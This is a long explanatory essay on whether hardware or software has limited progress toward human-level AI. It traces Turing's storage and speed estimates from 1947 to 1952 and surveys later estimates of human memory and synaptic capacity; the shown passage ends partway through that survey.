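# Is hardware the bottleneck for human-level AI? Turing's storage estimate, brain speed and clock speed, and the case that software is the gap

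## What it would mean for hardware to be the bottleneck

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to programme a computer with about 10^9 binary digits of storage to play an "imitation game" well. After five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly telling the computer from a human. Turing thought the necessary engineering advances would probably come, and he described the problem as "mainly one of programming".

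In the game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing's prediction also included the claim that people would soon own machines that were big and fast enough but would not know what to run on them. Other writers have held nearly the opposite view, that human-level artificial intelligence (AI) had to wait for far more computing power and that the programs would follow once that power was cheap.

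### Storage, speed and compute

A binary digit, or bit, is one choice between two values, such as 0 and 1. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, credited the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey and gave the example of a relay, an electrical switch that stores one bit because it has two stable positions. Three switches have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible settings, from off-off-off to on-on-on. A fourth switch doubles the number to 16. The number of switches is the base-2 logarithm of the number of settings, so log2 8 = 3 and log2 16 = 4.

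Turing defined a machine's storage capacity as log2 of the number of states it can be in. A wheel that clicks between three positions has a capacity of log2 3, or about 1.6 bits. The computer then working at Manchester had about 2^165,000 states, so its capacity was about 165,000 bits. The logarithm is convenient because joining two machines multiplies their numbers of states but adds their capacities. A capacity of 10^9 bits is about 6,000 times that of the Manchester machine, or 125 megabytes.

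Speed is harder to put in one number. A processor works in steps, timed by a regular signal. Its clock rate is the number of steps per second, measured in hertz, so a 3-gigahertz processor takes three billion steps per second. Clock rate affects serial speed, which is how fast a machine can carry out steps that depend on one another. For example, a second processor doesn't help calculate a savings account's balance year by year, because each year's balance depends on the previous year's. But a thousand processors can split the work of adding up a million salaries, with each one adding a thousand. This is parallelism, many units working at the same time, and a machine can have a lot of it with very little serial speed.

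A brain has billions of neurons working at once, each slow compared with an electronic circuit. A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, a spike in the first makes the second more or less likely to spike. Because neurons work in parallel, comparing a firing rate with a clock rate compares only serial speed.

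Most people measure total capacity in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a machine does per second. One floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. According to the US National Academies, a processor performed about a million FLOP/s in 1988 and more than a billion in 2004.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units loosely modelled on neurons. A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects the next. Training sets these parameters by repeatedly making small adjustments to improve the network's output on a large set of examples.

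Developers therefore need computing power at two stages. Training compute is the number of operations needed to produce the network, which is done once, and running compute is the number needed each time the network is used. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an expert review, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. A machine doing 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 3,200 years for that, so developers spread the work over very many processors. Running the trained network takes far less computation, so hardware that is ample for using a system can still be much too slow to train it. In the simplest design, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every word or word-fragment of output, so a network of 10^11 parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per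 fragment.

### Two counterfactual tests

Turing asked whether a particular digital computer could play the imitation game satisfactorily if it were given adequate storage, a suitable increase in speed and an appropriate programme. Storage and speed are hardware, the programme is software, and any of the three might be what is missing.

Two thought experiments help to show whether hardware or software is holding back human-level AI. The first keeps today's programs and training methods but makes the machines far larger. If that would be enough to reach human-level AI, there is a hardware bottleneck. The second keeps today's machines but gives them the best program that could possibly run on them. If that would be enough, there is a software gap.

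Hardware and software can both be the bottleneck at once. Suppose a firm must sort a million records within a minute, on a machine that makes 10^9 comparisons per second, and its programmers know only one method, which compares every record with every other. That takes 10^12 comparisons, or about 17 minutes, so the firm misses its deadline. A machine a hundred times faster would finish in ten seconds. The firm could also meet the deadline on its existing machine by using merge sort, which sorts small groups and then merges them. This needs only about 20 million comparisons, which would take a fiftieth of a second. With a different deadline or machine, the bottleneck could be different.

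| Situation | Old method, machine 100 times faster | Merge sort, existing machine | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million records, one minute allowed | 10 seconds | 0.02 seconds | Either input would do |
| A million records, one hour allowed | 10 seconds | 0.02 seconds | Nothing: the old method already takes only 17 minutes |
| A billion records, one minute allowed | 116 days | 30 seconds | Software |
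| A million records, one minute allowed, on a machine 10,000 times slower | 28 hours | 200 seconds | Both |

Whether hardware is the bottleneck also depends on the date and the price. Once merge sort is in every textbook, the owner of the slow machine in the last row lacks only hardware. If ten seconds on the faster machine cost more than the sorted list is worth, hardware is still the bottleneck even though the faster machine exists. For this reason, AI Impacts, a project that researches AI forecasting, includes cost in its definition. Its *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) defines hardware as "human-level" when it can perform as many computations per second as a brain at no greater cost than running a brain.

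Neither test is easy to carry out for intelligence. The first needs a limit on how much larger the machines may be, since almost anything passes with unlimited computing. Programmers have long known how to write a program that plays perfect chess by following every line of play to its end, but nobody can build a machine that would finish the search, and it would be odd to conclude that perfect chess lacks only hardware. The second test needs some idea of what the best possible program is. Mathematicians can prove that any sorting method that relies on comparisons must sometimes make about 18.5 million of them to order a million records, so merge sort is known to be close to the minimum. Nobody has a proof like that for conversation or research. Finding a program that does the job on existing machines would therefore show that there was a software gap, but failing to find one is only weak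 evidence that there is no gap.

The meaning of "software" has also widened since 1950, when Turing had in mind a table of instructions. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, counts as software the design of the network, the training method, the data, and the "scaffolding", the ordinary code around a network that lets it use tools or work in stages. Data could also count as a separate input. A trained network is hard to classify because it is a program that developers produce by using computing power. Suppose some list of parameters would give human-level performance on a machine that anyone can buy today, but finding the list would take a training run larger than all the world's processors could complete. Software is the gap if we judge by the compute needed to run the program, but hardware is the bottleneck if we judge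 by the compute needed to train it with the methods now known. Anyone who claims that software is the gap therefore needs to say which measure they are using.

Scarcity also comes in degrees, which the yes-or-no tests hide. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* borrows a standard formula from economics for this. Let L be the amount of AI labour that goes into research, K the amount of computing available for it, and Y the resulting output. With one illustrative choice of constants,

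Y = (0.5 L^−0.2 + 0.5 K^−0.2)^−5.

If K is fixed at 1 and L is also 1, output is 1. Doubling labour raises output to about 1.4, and multiplying it by a thousand raises output to only about 10. No amount of labour takes output past 32, because the first term shrinks towards zero and leaves 0.5^−5. Extra labour always helps here, but the fixed input still caps output. Other constants give a different ceiling or none, so the formula defines "bottleneck" precisely but doesn't show how tight the real one is.

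Whether hardware is the bottleneck matters largely because it affects what happens after the first human-level AI is built. Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises an argument that he and Carl Shulman had presented at a conference. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its builders can afford, leaving little computing for further copies. If software is the limit, hardware will have kept improving while researchers looked for the right ideas, so once they find them they can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones. This surplus is usually called a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as enough existing hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time the software arrives. The argument depends on the computing needed to run a system, and the 2010 version does not account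 for the computing needed to train one. A developer who needed an enormous machine for training could use it to run copies once training ended, even if hardware had been the limit all along.

### Three goals

"Human-level AI" can mean at least three things, with different demands on hardware.

Turing's prediction was about a narrow test, a five-minute written conversation with an average interrogator. The machine succeeds if interrogators mistake it for a human often enough. Turing chose a written format so that the machine would not need a face, voice or hands. It does not need to be right very often either. Turing expected it to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because accuracy would give it away.

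Doing all human intellectual work is harder than passing Turing's test. Turing hoped that machines would eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", but he gave no date or storage figure for this. An engineer or a lawyer has to be correct, often over weeks, and a client who checks the work will judge it more strictly than an interrogator judges a five-minute conversation. Evidence that a modest machine can hold a conversation is therefore weak evidence that it could do these jobs.

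The third goal is to simulate a brain, reproducing what its neurons and synapses do in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. The hardware required then depends on the brain, even if there are easier ways to do the same task. Turing saw that a computer can imitate a system's answers without simulating the system. He granted that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, one that jumps between definite states as a digital computer does, and that a small error in the size of one nerve impulse can make a large difference to the next. He replied with the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. A digital computer cannot predict exactly what the analyser will print when asked for the value of π. But it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, mostly picking 3.14, and an interrogator will struggle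 to tell the two apart, which is good enough for the imitation game.

An accurate brain simulation running at full speed should also be able to do the other two things, so human-level work requires at most as much running compute as the simulation, and probably much less. LessWrong's *Computing overhang*, an entry on a discussion forum, gives the usual reason: the brain evolved without a plan, so its algorithms are unlikely to be the most efficient available. The importance of speed also depends on the goal. A simulation running at a thousandth of normal speed would need three and a half days for five minutes of conversation, so it would lose the imitation game, though it might still prove a theorem. Simulation also has its own software problem, since, as Sandberg noted, the neuroscience could delay it long after the hardware was ready.

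### What could count as evidence

Turing argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any discrete-state machine, given the right program. His argument covers what kind of hardware is needed, but not how much storage or speed is enough. Brain measurements, such as the number of synapses or the firing rate, show how much one working design uses, but another design might need far less. Converting these measurements into FLOP/s also requires an assumption about how many arithmetic operations it takes to do the work of a synapse.

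Researchers' opinions are another kind of evidence. Salamon (2011) wrote that most AI researchers at the time suspected software was the bottleneck. Their opinions carry some weight because people who write programs know where those programs fail, but hardly any of them had tried their methods on a machine a million times larger. A survey can measure how many researchers hold a view, but it still measures only what they believe.

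Controlled experiments come closest to the two tests because they change one input and hold the other fixed. *Measuring hardware overhang*, another LessWrong piece, compares chess programs this way and puts the modern program Stockfish, running on a 1994 personal computer, level with Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat the world champion in 1997. Chess in the mid-1990s therefore seems to have passed both tests, since IBM reached that level with special hardware and a better program could have reached it without that hardware. The result covers only one game, though, and Stockfish's developers had the faster machines of later decades to work on.

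A system in everyday use shows that its hardware and software together were enough for its tasks at that date, but not that a smaller machine would have failed. Forecasts are even weaker evidence about whether hardware or software is scarce, because they usually assume an answer. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) sets out the typical argument that processing power beyond that of the human brain will be cheap within several decades, that software for human-level AI will probably follow within two decades of that, and that such AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. The first premise extends a measurable trend, while the second assumes that software will follow hardware. Such a forecast becomes informative when its dates arrive, because if cheap hardware is available on schedule but the software is not, hardware was not the only thing missing.

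## Turing's argument from 1947 to 1952

Turing's 1950 forecast included a date, a machine size and a pass mark. He had been working towards it since at least 1947, and the argument appears in a lecture from that year, a 1948 report, the 1950 paper, a 1951 radio talk and a 1952 radio discussion. In 1947 he thought storage was the main thing missing. By 1950 he expected engineers to supply it, and thought the harder problem was knowing what to store.

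### The 1947 lecture: storage before speed

In 1945 Turing joined the National Physical Laboratory in London to design an electronic computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE). In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing (1947) described the design to the London Mathematical Society before the machine was built. Copeland (2004) reprints the lecture in *The Essential Turing* and describes it as the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence.

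Turing told his audience that a large memory mattered much more than fast multiplication. Speed would make the machine commercially valuable, but without a large store it could do only "rather trivial operations", so he called storage capacity "the more fundamental requirement". His 1936 work on the universal machine helps explain why. A universal machine can do the work of any other computing machine if it is given a description of that machine. At each step it looks up in the description what the other machine would do. Copying a more complicated machine takes a longer description, and so more storage, but the universal machine itself doesn't have to become more complicated.

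A store also has to be fast to read. Turing estimated that a machine using a long tape with three million entries would have to wind past a million of them, on average, to reach the next one it needed. Electronic valves could deliver a digit almost at once, but storage was scarce partly because of their price. Each digit took two valves, so storing an ordinary novel would cost many millions of pounds.

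As a compromise, the ACE was to use five-foot tubes of mercury. A crystal at one end turns electrical pulses into sound waves, which take about a thousandth of a second to travel down the tube. A crystal at the far end turns them back into pulses, and a circuit amplifies these and feeds them in again. With pulses a millionth of a second apart, one tube holds 1,024 binary digits, and 200 tubes hold about 200,000. Turing guessed that this was comparable with the memory of a minnow.

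By comparison, the ACE would be more than fast enough. Turing expected it to do the work of about 10,000 people calculating by hand. Each instruction took up 32 digits, so the memory could hold only about 6,000 of them. Turing calculated that if the machine carried out each instruction once, it would finish within sixteen seconds, even if every instruction took the longest possible time. Programmers therefore had to write instructions that the machine could use repeatedly.

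Turing put the capacity of the human brain at probably about 10^10 binary digits, or 50,000 times the ACE's. But he thought most of this went on visual impressions and other "comparatively wasteful" uses, and that a few million digits, ten or twenty times what the ACE was to have, might be enough for real progress, especially in a limited field such as chess. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience by altering its own instructions, not just one that played chess well. He thought it would probably be quite easy to write instructions with which the ACE could beat an average player, and he would not have considered such a victory very significant. He expected experiments on learning to become possible once somebody could provide a reasonably large memory, so on this account hardware was holding up even the start of the research.

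### The 1948 report: memory and trainable networks

The ACE made little progress over the next year. The Post Office engineers who were supposed to build it were busy with the national telephone system and could spare only two men, and Turing's group kept changing the design. Copeland thinks that slightly better management could have produced a small working version in 1948. Disheartened, Turing took a year's leave in Cambridge to study whether a machine could do the work of the higher parts of the brain. He wrote a report on this called "Intelligent Machinery", but the laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, dismissed it as a "schoolboy's essay", and Turing never published it.

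Turing returned to memory in the report when he answered the objection that machines can do only simple, repetitive jobs. He had told the mathematicians in 1947 that a machine with a finite memory must eventually repeat itself. Without new input, it does the same thing whenever it returns to the same state, so it can avoid repetition only until it runs out of new states. In the report he put the ACE's limit at about 10^60,000 operations. That is roughly 2^200,000, the number of states of a store of 200,000 digits, so the limit is set by the ACE's storage capacity. In 1950 Turing wrote that complaining about a machine's lack of diverse behaviour was just another way of complaining about its small storage capacity.

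A large store allows varied behaviour but does not produce it by itself. A simple counter could run through 10^60,000 different states without doing anything interesting. A machine with a small store can also be hard to predict. Turing moved to Manchester University in 1948 and wrote a programme there that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

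Most of the report is about learning. Turing described networks of simple units that resemble neurons, connected largely at random. In one kind, every unit has two inputs and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. A trainer can set each connection to transmit or block signals, and so gradually turn a random network into one that does a particular job. Turing thought that an infant's cortex was an unorganised machine of this sort. He also claimed to have proved that a large enough network could be trained into a universal machine with a given storage capacity, though the proof is now lost. Copeland points out that a network connected exactly as Turing described cannot compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, but a small change to the connections fixes this.

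Turing did this work with pencil and paper because he had no computer to simulate a network on. He planned to let a simulation run for a while and then break in, like an inspector of schools, to see what progress it had made. Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley were the first to run such simulations, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1954, with no more than 128 neurons. Hardware held this work back, but it was not the only obstacle. Once Turing had a computer at Manchester, he used it to study biological growth, and Copeland finds no sign that he ever simulated his networks on it.

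### The 1950 estimate

By 1950 Turing was programming a working machine that kept most of its digits on 64 magnetic tracks and about 10,000 more in eight electronic tubes. His estimate of what the imitation game would need is a single paragraph in the 1950 paper, and he admitted he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views.

Turing began with estimates of the brain's storage capacity, which he said ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, without saying who had made them or how. He favoured the lower values, as he had in 1947. He believed that the brain used only a very small fraction of its capacity for the higher types of thinking, and probably used most of the rest to store visual impressions. He would therefore be surprised if playing the game satisfactorily took more than 10^9 digits, "at any rate against a blind man". An interrogator can ask a sighted person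 what things look like, but a machine competing against a blind man can do without most of that knowledge.

The answer depends heavily on which brain estimate is used, and the estimates range from 10^10 to 10^15 digits. Turing's store of 10^9 digits is a tenth of the lowest. If he had started from the highest and again taken a tenth, he would have arrived at 10^14 digits and probably at a much later date. The paper does not rule out the highest estimate, and later measurements of the brain bear directly on which one to use. Turing also treated 10^9 as a ceiling, saying he would be surprised if the game needed more, so it might need much less.

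Turing noted that the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had a capacity of 2 × 10^9, so the machine would have to store about half that much. He thought a store of 10^7 was already very practicable with existing techniques. That would be about sixty times the capacity of the Manchester machine, and engineers would still have to increase it another hundredfold.

Turing thought that the machines probably needed no improvement in speed. The parts of computers of the time that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which gave a "margin of safety" to cover losses of speed "arising in many ways". He did not list these losses. The margin is only in serial speed, so whether it was real depends on how much of it the brain's parallelism offsets.

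The prediction is more modest than many later versions of it. An interrogator who guesses is right half the time, so a machine could meet Turing's 70 per cent standard and still be noticeably worse than a person. Turing also predicted only that such a programme would be possible in fifty years, not that anyone would have written it by then. He thought the only really satisfactory support for the prediction would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

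### The labour sum and the child machine

With storage left to the engineers and speed already sufficient, the remaining problem was to write the programme. Turing estimated the labour from his own output, which was about a thousand digits of programme a day. About sixty workers, he wrote, might finish the job in the fifty years:

60 workers × 1,000 digits a day × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits.

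The store holds 10^9 digits. (Reprints sometimes lose the superscript and give the capacity as "109", but the calculation works only with 10^9.) Turing took the fifty years from his prediction and the rate of a thousand digits a day from his own experience, then worked out how many workers the job would need. The exact answer is 55, assuming that they work every day of the year and that nothing goes "into the waste-paper basket", in Turing's words. The second assumption is less realistic, because programmers usually discard some of what they write.

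The same rate shows how the shortage would change as machines grew.

| Store | Binary digits | Time for one programmer to fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester machine in 1950 | 165,000 | 5½ months |
| ACE as described in 1947 | 200,000 | 6½ months |
| "Very practicable" in 1950 | 10^7 | 27 years |
| The imitation game | 10^9 | 2,700 years |
| The brain, lowest estimate | 10^10 | 27,000 years |

One person could fill the Manchester machine's small store in less than half a year, so the store soon limited what a programmer could do. With a store of 10^9 digits, the limit would be the work of writing programmes. This may partly explain why Turing put storage first in 1947, when he was designing a machine with a small memory, and programming first in 1950, when he was writing programmes every day.

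A government could easily have hired sixty people, though. The estimate assumes that the workers knew what to write, but they did not. Turing said only that some "more expeditious method" seemed desirable, and then proposed one.

Turing argued that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He suggested writing a programme to imitate a child and then teaching it, instead of writing one to imitate an adult. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If he was right, people would only have to write the small mechanism, and teaching would fill in the rest. He did not expect to get the child machine right the first time. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again, with the changes acting like mutations in evolution. He thought this should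 be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

Turing's teaching method began with rewards and punishments. A reward makes the machine more likely to repeat what it just did, and a punishment makes it less likely. But a teacher using only these signals can convey at most one binary digit of information per reward or punishment. Turing gave the example of a pupil who has to discover the text of a poem by guessing and is hit for each wrong guess, which would mean a great many blows. Filling a store of 10^9 digits this way would take at least 10^9 signals, or about 32 years at one per second nonstop. Turing wanted a second, "unemotional" channel, through which the teacher could give orders and state facts in some language. Rewards and punishments would train the machine to obey orders given in that language, and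 the teacher would then use the language to convey most of the content.

Turing left the design of the child machine open. It could be as simple as possible, or it could start with a complete system of logical inference, in which case definitions and propositions would take up much of the store. Either way, a child machine reduces the amount that people have to write but needs just as much storage, because the storage must be there before teaching can fill it. Nobody could test the method properly on a machine the size of the one at Manchester, so the shortage of storage was also delaying the search for the right programme.

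Turing also said little about the computing needed for teaching. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. If its parts let it think a thousand times faster than a human, it could get through twenty years of childhood in about a week, but only with a teacher who could keep up. A human teacher would still need years, and would need them again for each new design. His storage and speed figures are for the machine that plays the imitation game, and give little indication of what it would take to produce that machine. He reported that he had taught one child machine a few things, but said his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as really successful.

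### Paper on a desert island

In 1951 Turing gave a radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, in which he separated the two shortages more clearly than he had in the paper. He argued that if a brain is a machine whose behaviour can in principle be predicted by calculation, then a digital computer with the right programme and enough storage and speed can imitate it. The physicist Sir Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy made such prediction impossible even in theory, and Turing accepted that people could reasonably challenge the assumption. He thought existing computers probably lacked the storage, "though they may well have the speed".

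Imitating something as complicated as the human brain would probably need a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. A machine of the same size or smaller would do if engineers found better ways to store information. The machine would not have to be more complicated than the Manchester computer.

The hundredfold increase is hard to reconcile with the 1950 paper. A hundred times the 165,000 digits that Turing gave there is about 1.7 × 10^7, a sixtieth of the 10^9 he had suggested for the game. Oddly, the smaller figure goes with the more ambitious goal, since the talk discussed imitating a brain and the paper only five minutes of typed conversation. He may have had in mind the larger machine that Manchester received in 1951, the Ferranti Mark I, but its store would have had to hold 10^7 digits for a hundredfold increase to reach 10^9. The two figures are consistent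 if read as limits rather than as measurements. In the talk he said "at least" a hundred times, which makes 1.7 × 10^7 a minimum, and in the paper he said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10^9.

Turing explained the programming problem with an analogy. Two men want to write their autobiographies, and one has had a much more eventful life than the other. He will need more paper and will have to think harder about what to say. Paper is normally easy to get, and a shortage of it is only "a technical or financial problem". Thinking of what to say is the more fundamental difficulty, and it would be worse if he were writing about something he knew nothing about, such as family life on Mars. Turing said that programming a computer to behave like a brain was like trying to write the book about Mars while on a desert island. There was not enough paper, and "we don't know what we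 would write down if we had it".

Both hardware and software were inadequate in 1951, and it is hard to maintain that Turing thought only software was missing. That reading rests mostly on his 1950 remark that the problem was "mainly one of programming", but in the next sentence he said that advances in engineering would have to come too. By his own account, he would not have known in 1951 what programme to put into a machine, however large it was. Even a perfect programme would probably not have fitted into any computer then in existence.

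Unlike many later writers, he thought engineering would probably provide what the game required. He pointed out that until fairly recently even a thousand digits of storage had been very rare, and now 10^7 was within reach. He had no such trend to cite for programming. He said in the talk that very little research had yet been done, and that nobody knew which of the many available ideas were important. So the usual reading is a fair account of what he expected to be missing by about 2000, but it is wrong about 1950.

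In 1947 Turing called storage more fundamental than speed. In 1951 he called knowing what to write (the programme) more fundamental than having the paper (the storage). The two remarks are compatible, and together they put the programme first, storage second and speed last.

### At least a hundred years

In the 1951 talk, Turing still thought it would probably be possible by the end of the century to programme a machine so that people would find it "extremely difficult" to guess whether a man or the machine was answering their questions. He was soon much more cautious. The BBC's Third Programme broadcast the discussion *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952) on 14 and 23 January. Turing spoke with Max Newman, the mathematician who had brought him to Manchester; Geoffrey Jefferson, who took part as a physiologist; and Richard Braithwaite,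 who chaired.

Turing proposed a new version of his test. A jury puts questions to a hidden witness, who sends back typewritten answers. The jurors must not be experts on machines, and each jury judges several witnesses, some of them real men, so that it cannot simply answer "machine" every time. The machine may use tricks such as pausing or making spelling mistakes. To pass, the machine has to convince a considerable proportion of the jury that it is a man. Newman remarked that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred". Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say," according to the script that Copeland reprints.

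That puts success no earlier than 2052, half a century after the date in the 1950 paper. The easiest explanation is that he was talking about a harder test, though it is harder only in some ways. In 1950 he allowed five minutes and asked only that interrogators be wrong three times in ten, whereas he now set no time limit and wanted the pretence to be "reasonably convincing". But the jury sees one witness at a time, so it cannot compare the machine's answers directly with a person's, as the interrogator could in 1950. The 1950 game did not bar any subjects either. The standard in the 1951 talk, that people should find it extremely difficult to tell, is also at least as demanding as the jury test, yet he gave the earlier date for it. He may have become less confident within a year, or he may have been agreeing with Newman in conversation. He gave no reason for the figure, and it would be unwise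 to rely heavily on it.

If Turing had become less confident, his experience of teaching machines could be why. He told the others that he had tried to teach a machine some simple operation, and that it learned so slowly that he had to intervene a great deal before he got any results. Jefferson asked whether Turing or the machine was learning, and Turing supposed that they both were. He hoped that each thing the machine learned would make the next one easier. Braithwaite doubted that such teaching would be enough. He said that people learn from whatever interests them, and that their interests come from their appetites and instincts, so a machine would need something similar to learn as widely.

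Speed came up again when Newman asked how a machine could invent a new concept. Turing suggested that it could combine words more or less at random and score the results, and might learn to group rain, hail, snow and sleet together as "precipitation". Newman asked if that would take prohibitively long. Turing agreed that it would be "shockingly slow", but said the machine could start with easy cases and improve its methods as it went. Two years earlier he had thought the machines were probably fast enough already. That may have been true for a finished programme answering questions, but a machine that had to find its own ideas by trial and error would need to be far faster.

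## How much storage a mind needs

Turing based his figure of 10^9 binary digits for the imitation game on estimates of the brain's capacity that ran from 10^10 to 10^15. Later estimates of human memory run from about 10^9 bits to more than 10^20. They differ so much mainly because some researchers counted the signals that reach the brain's cells, others counted the states that its synapses can take, and others counted what people still remember when tested.

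### Counting every signal

The highest well-known figure comes from a book by the mathematician John von Neumann, published in 1958. He began with receptors, the nerve cells that respond to things such as light or pressure. A standard receptor seemed to accept about 14 distinct impressions a second, and he counted each as one bit. He then treated all the nervous system's nerve cells, which he put at 10^10, as receptors of some kind. He also assumed that the brain never truly erases anything in a lifetime of 60 years, or about 2 × 10^9 seconds:

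14 bits per second × 10^10 cells × 2 × 10^9 seconds = 2.8 × 10^20 bits.

Von Neumann meant this estimate only as a rough guide, and he admitted that nobody knew where in the nervous system memory was. If the memory were spread evenly, each nerve cell would hold 2.8 × 10^10 bits, which is 28 times the storage Turing thought a machine would need to play the imitation game.

Two of the assumptions inflate the total. Most brain cells receive their signals from other cells, so if one flash of light sets off a chain of a thousand cells, the sum counts a thousand bits when perhaps one arrived. People also do not keep everything that arrives. Figures in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) help separate the two errors. It puts the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. An advanced typist, for example, makes ten keystrokes a second, and each letter of English carries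 only about one bit because the letters before it make it easy to guess. The senses take in about 10^8 times as much, or 10^9 bits per second.

Von Neumann's rate was 1.4 × 10^11 bits per second, 140 times what the senses take in, because he treated inner cells as receptors. The assumption that the brain keeps everything is a far bigger problem. If people absorb information about as fast as they can act on it, someone who never slept and never forgot would collect only 2 × 10^10 bits in 60 years.

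Another of von Neumann's points has held up better. A machine that does one step at a time has to store the results of early steps until later steps use them, while a brain that does the steps in parallel may not. A serial computer could therefore need more memory than a brain for the same job.

### Measuring what people remember

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, worked from people's performance rather than from anatomy. Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, treated memory like a telephone line that carries information from the past to the future. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes the experiments Landauer analysed, some of which were Landauer's own. People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. They took a test minutes to days later, often true-or-false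 or multiple choice so that even a vague memory would help. In many of the experiments, a second group took the test without having seen the material. The difference between the two groups' scores showed how much came from memory rather than guessing.

To convert a test score for pictures into bits, Landauer imagined that the brain stores each picture as a random code (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019, *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*). If the codes are short, a new picture will sometimes have the same code as an old one and mistakenly look familiar.

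A 1970 experiment by the psychologist Standing and two colleagues shows how the conversion works. They showed people 2,560 photographs for 5 or 10 seconds each. The subjects then saw pairs of photographs, one old and one new, and picked the old one about 90 per cent of the time, even after a day and a half. The calculation assumes that every error occurs because the new photograph has the same code as an old one. Both photographs then look familiar, so the subject has to guess and is wrong half the time. Errors in 10 per cent of pairs therefore mean matches in 20 per cent. With 2,560 codes already in use, a 20 per cent chance of a match implies about 12,800 possible codes. Since log2 12,800 is about 13.6, each photograph needs 13 or 14 bits, within Landauer's range of 10 to 14. Dividing by the viewing time gives 1.4 to 2.7 bits per second.

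According to Merkle, Landauer found that people learned about 2 bits per second from every kind of material. Someone who learned at that rate for 16 waking hours a day would gain about 4.2 × 10^7 bits a year, and about 2.9 × 10^9 in 70 years.

Forgetting lowers the total. If a person learns a bits a year and loses a fraction f of the current stock each year, the stock after T years is

M = (a / f)(1 − e^(−fT)).

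The amount a person remembers grows quickly at first and then levels off at a/f, the yearly gain divided by the fraction lost each year, where losses cancel gains. If people lost, say, 5 per cent a year, they would have about 8 × 10^8 bits left at 70. To bring the total down to 10^8, they would have to lose about 40 per cent a year. Forgetting therefore matters less than one might expect, and Landauer's estimates were all around 10^9 bits, which is also Turing's figure for the imitation game.

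A test like this finds only the minimum information needed to explain the scores. People who recognise a photograph can often describe it too, and a 14-bit code is too short to hold a description. Merkle thought the estimate was probably accurate only to within a factor of ten, and noted that it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. It also leaves out whatever a brain has at birth, which someone would have to write into the child machine in Turing's scheme. After another researcher published a detailed critique, Landauer (1988) defended a claim about what people retain, not about everything the mind needs to work, in *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

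The imitation game mostly needs language, and Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much information a person has to learn to know English. For each part of the language, they counted information as the reduction in a learner's uncertainty. They assumed 40,000 words and idioms, placed each meaning in a 300-dimensional space, and allowed one bit per dimension, which gives 12 million bits for word meanings, nearly all of the total. The sounds of the words add about 400,000 bits and grammar only about 700. The total is about 12.5 million bits, with a lower bound of 0.8 million and an upper bound of 41 million.

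That is an eightieth of Turing's storage estimate, and close to the 10^7 digits he considered very practicable in 1950. But 300 bits for "accordion" are only enough to distinguish the word's meaning from other words' meanings. They don't include what an accordion sounds like or who plays one, and an interrogator could ask about either.

### What synapses could hold

In 1986 Landauer pointed out that the most commonly quoted figure for human memory was just an old estimate of the number of synapses in the cortex, so it assumed one bit per synapse. The number of bits depends on how many different strengths a synapse can have and how precisely the brain can set them.

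Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a way to measure that precision. They used an electron microscope to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form new memories. Many synapses there sit on spines, small knobs on the branches of the receiving neuron, and a larger spine head generally means a stronger synapse. Occasionally one neuron's output fibre makes two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have had the same history of signals, so they should be the same size if experience sets their strength. Any difference in size shows how imprecisely their strength is set.

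The block contained ten such pairs, and the researchers added seven from two other animals. The paired spine heads were almost identical in volume, typically varying by about 8 per cent around their average. When one fibre made synapses on two different branches, which have different histories, the sizes matched no better than those of random pairs.

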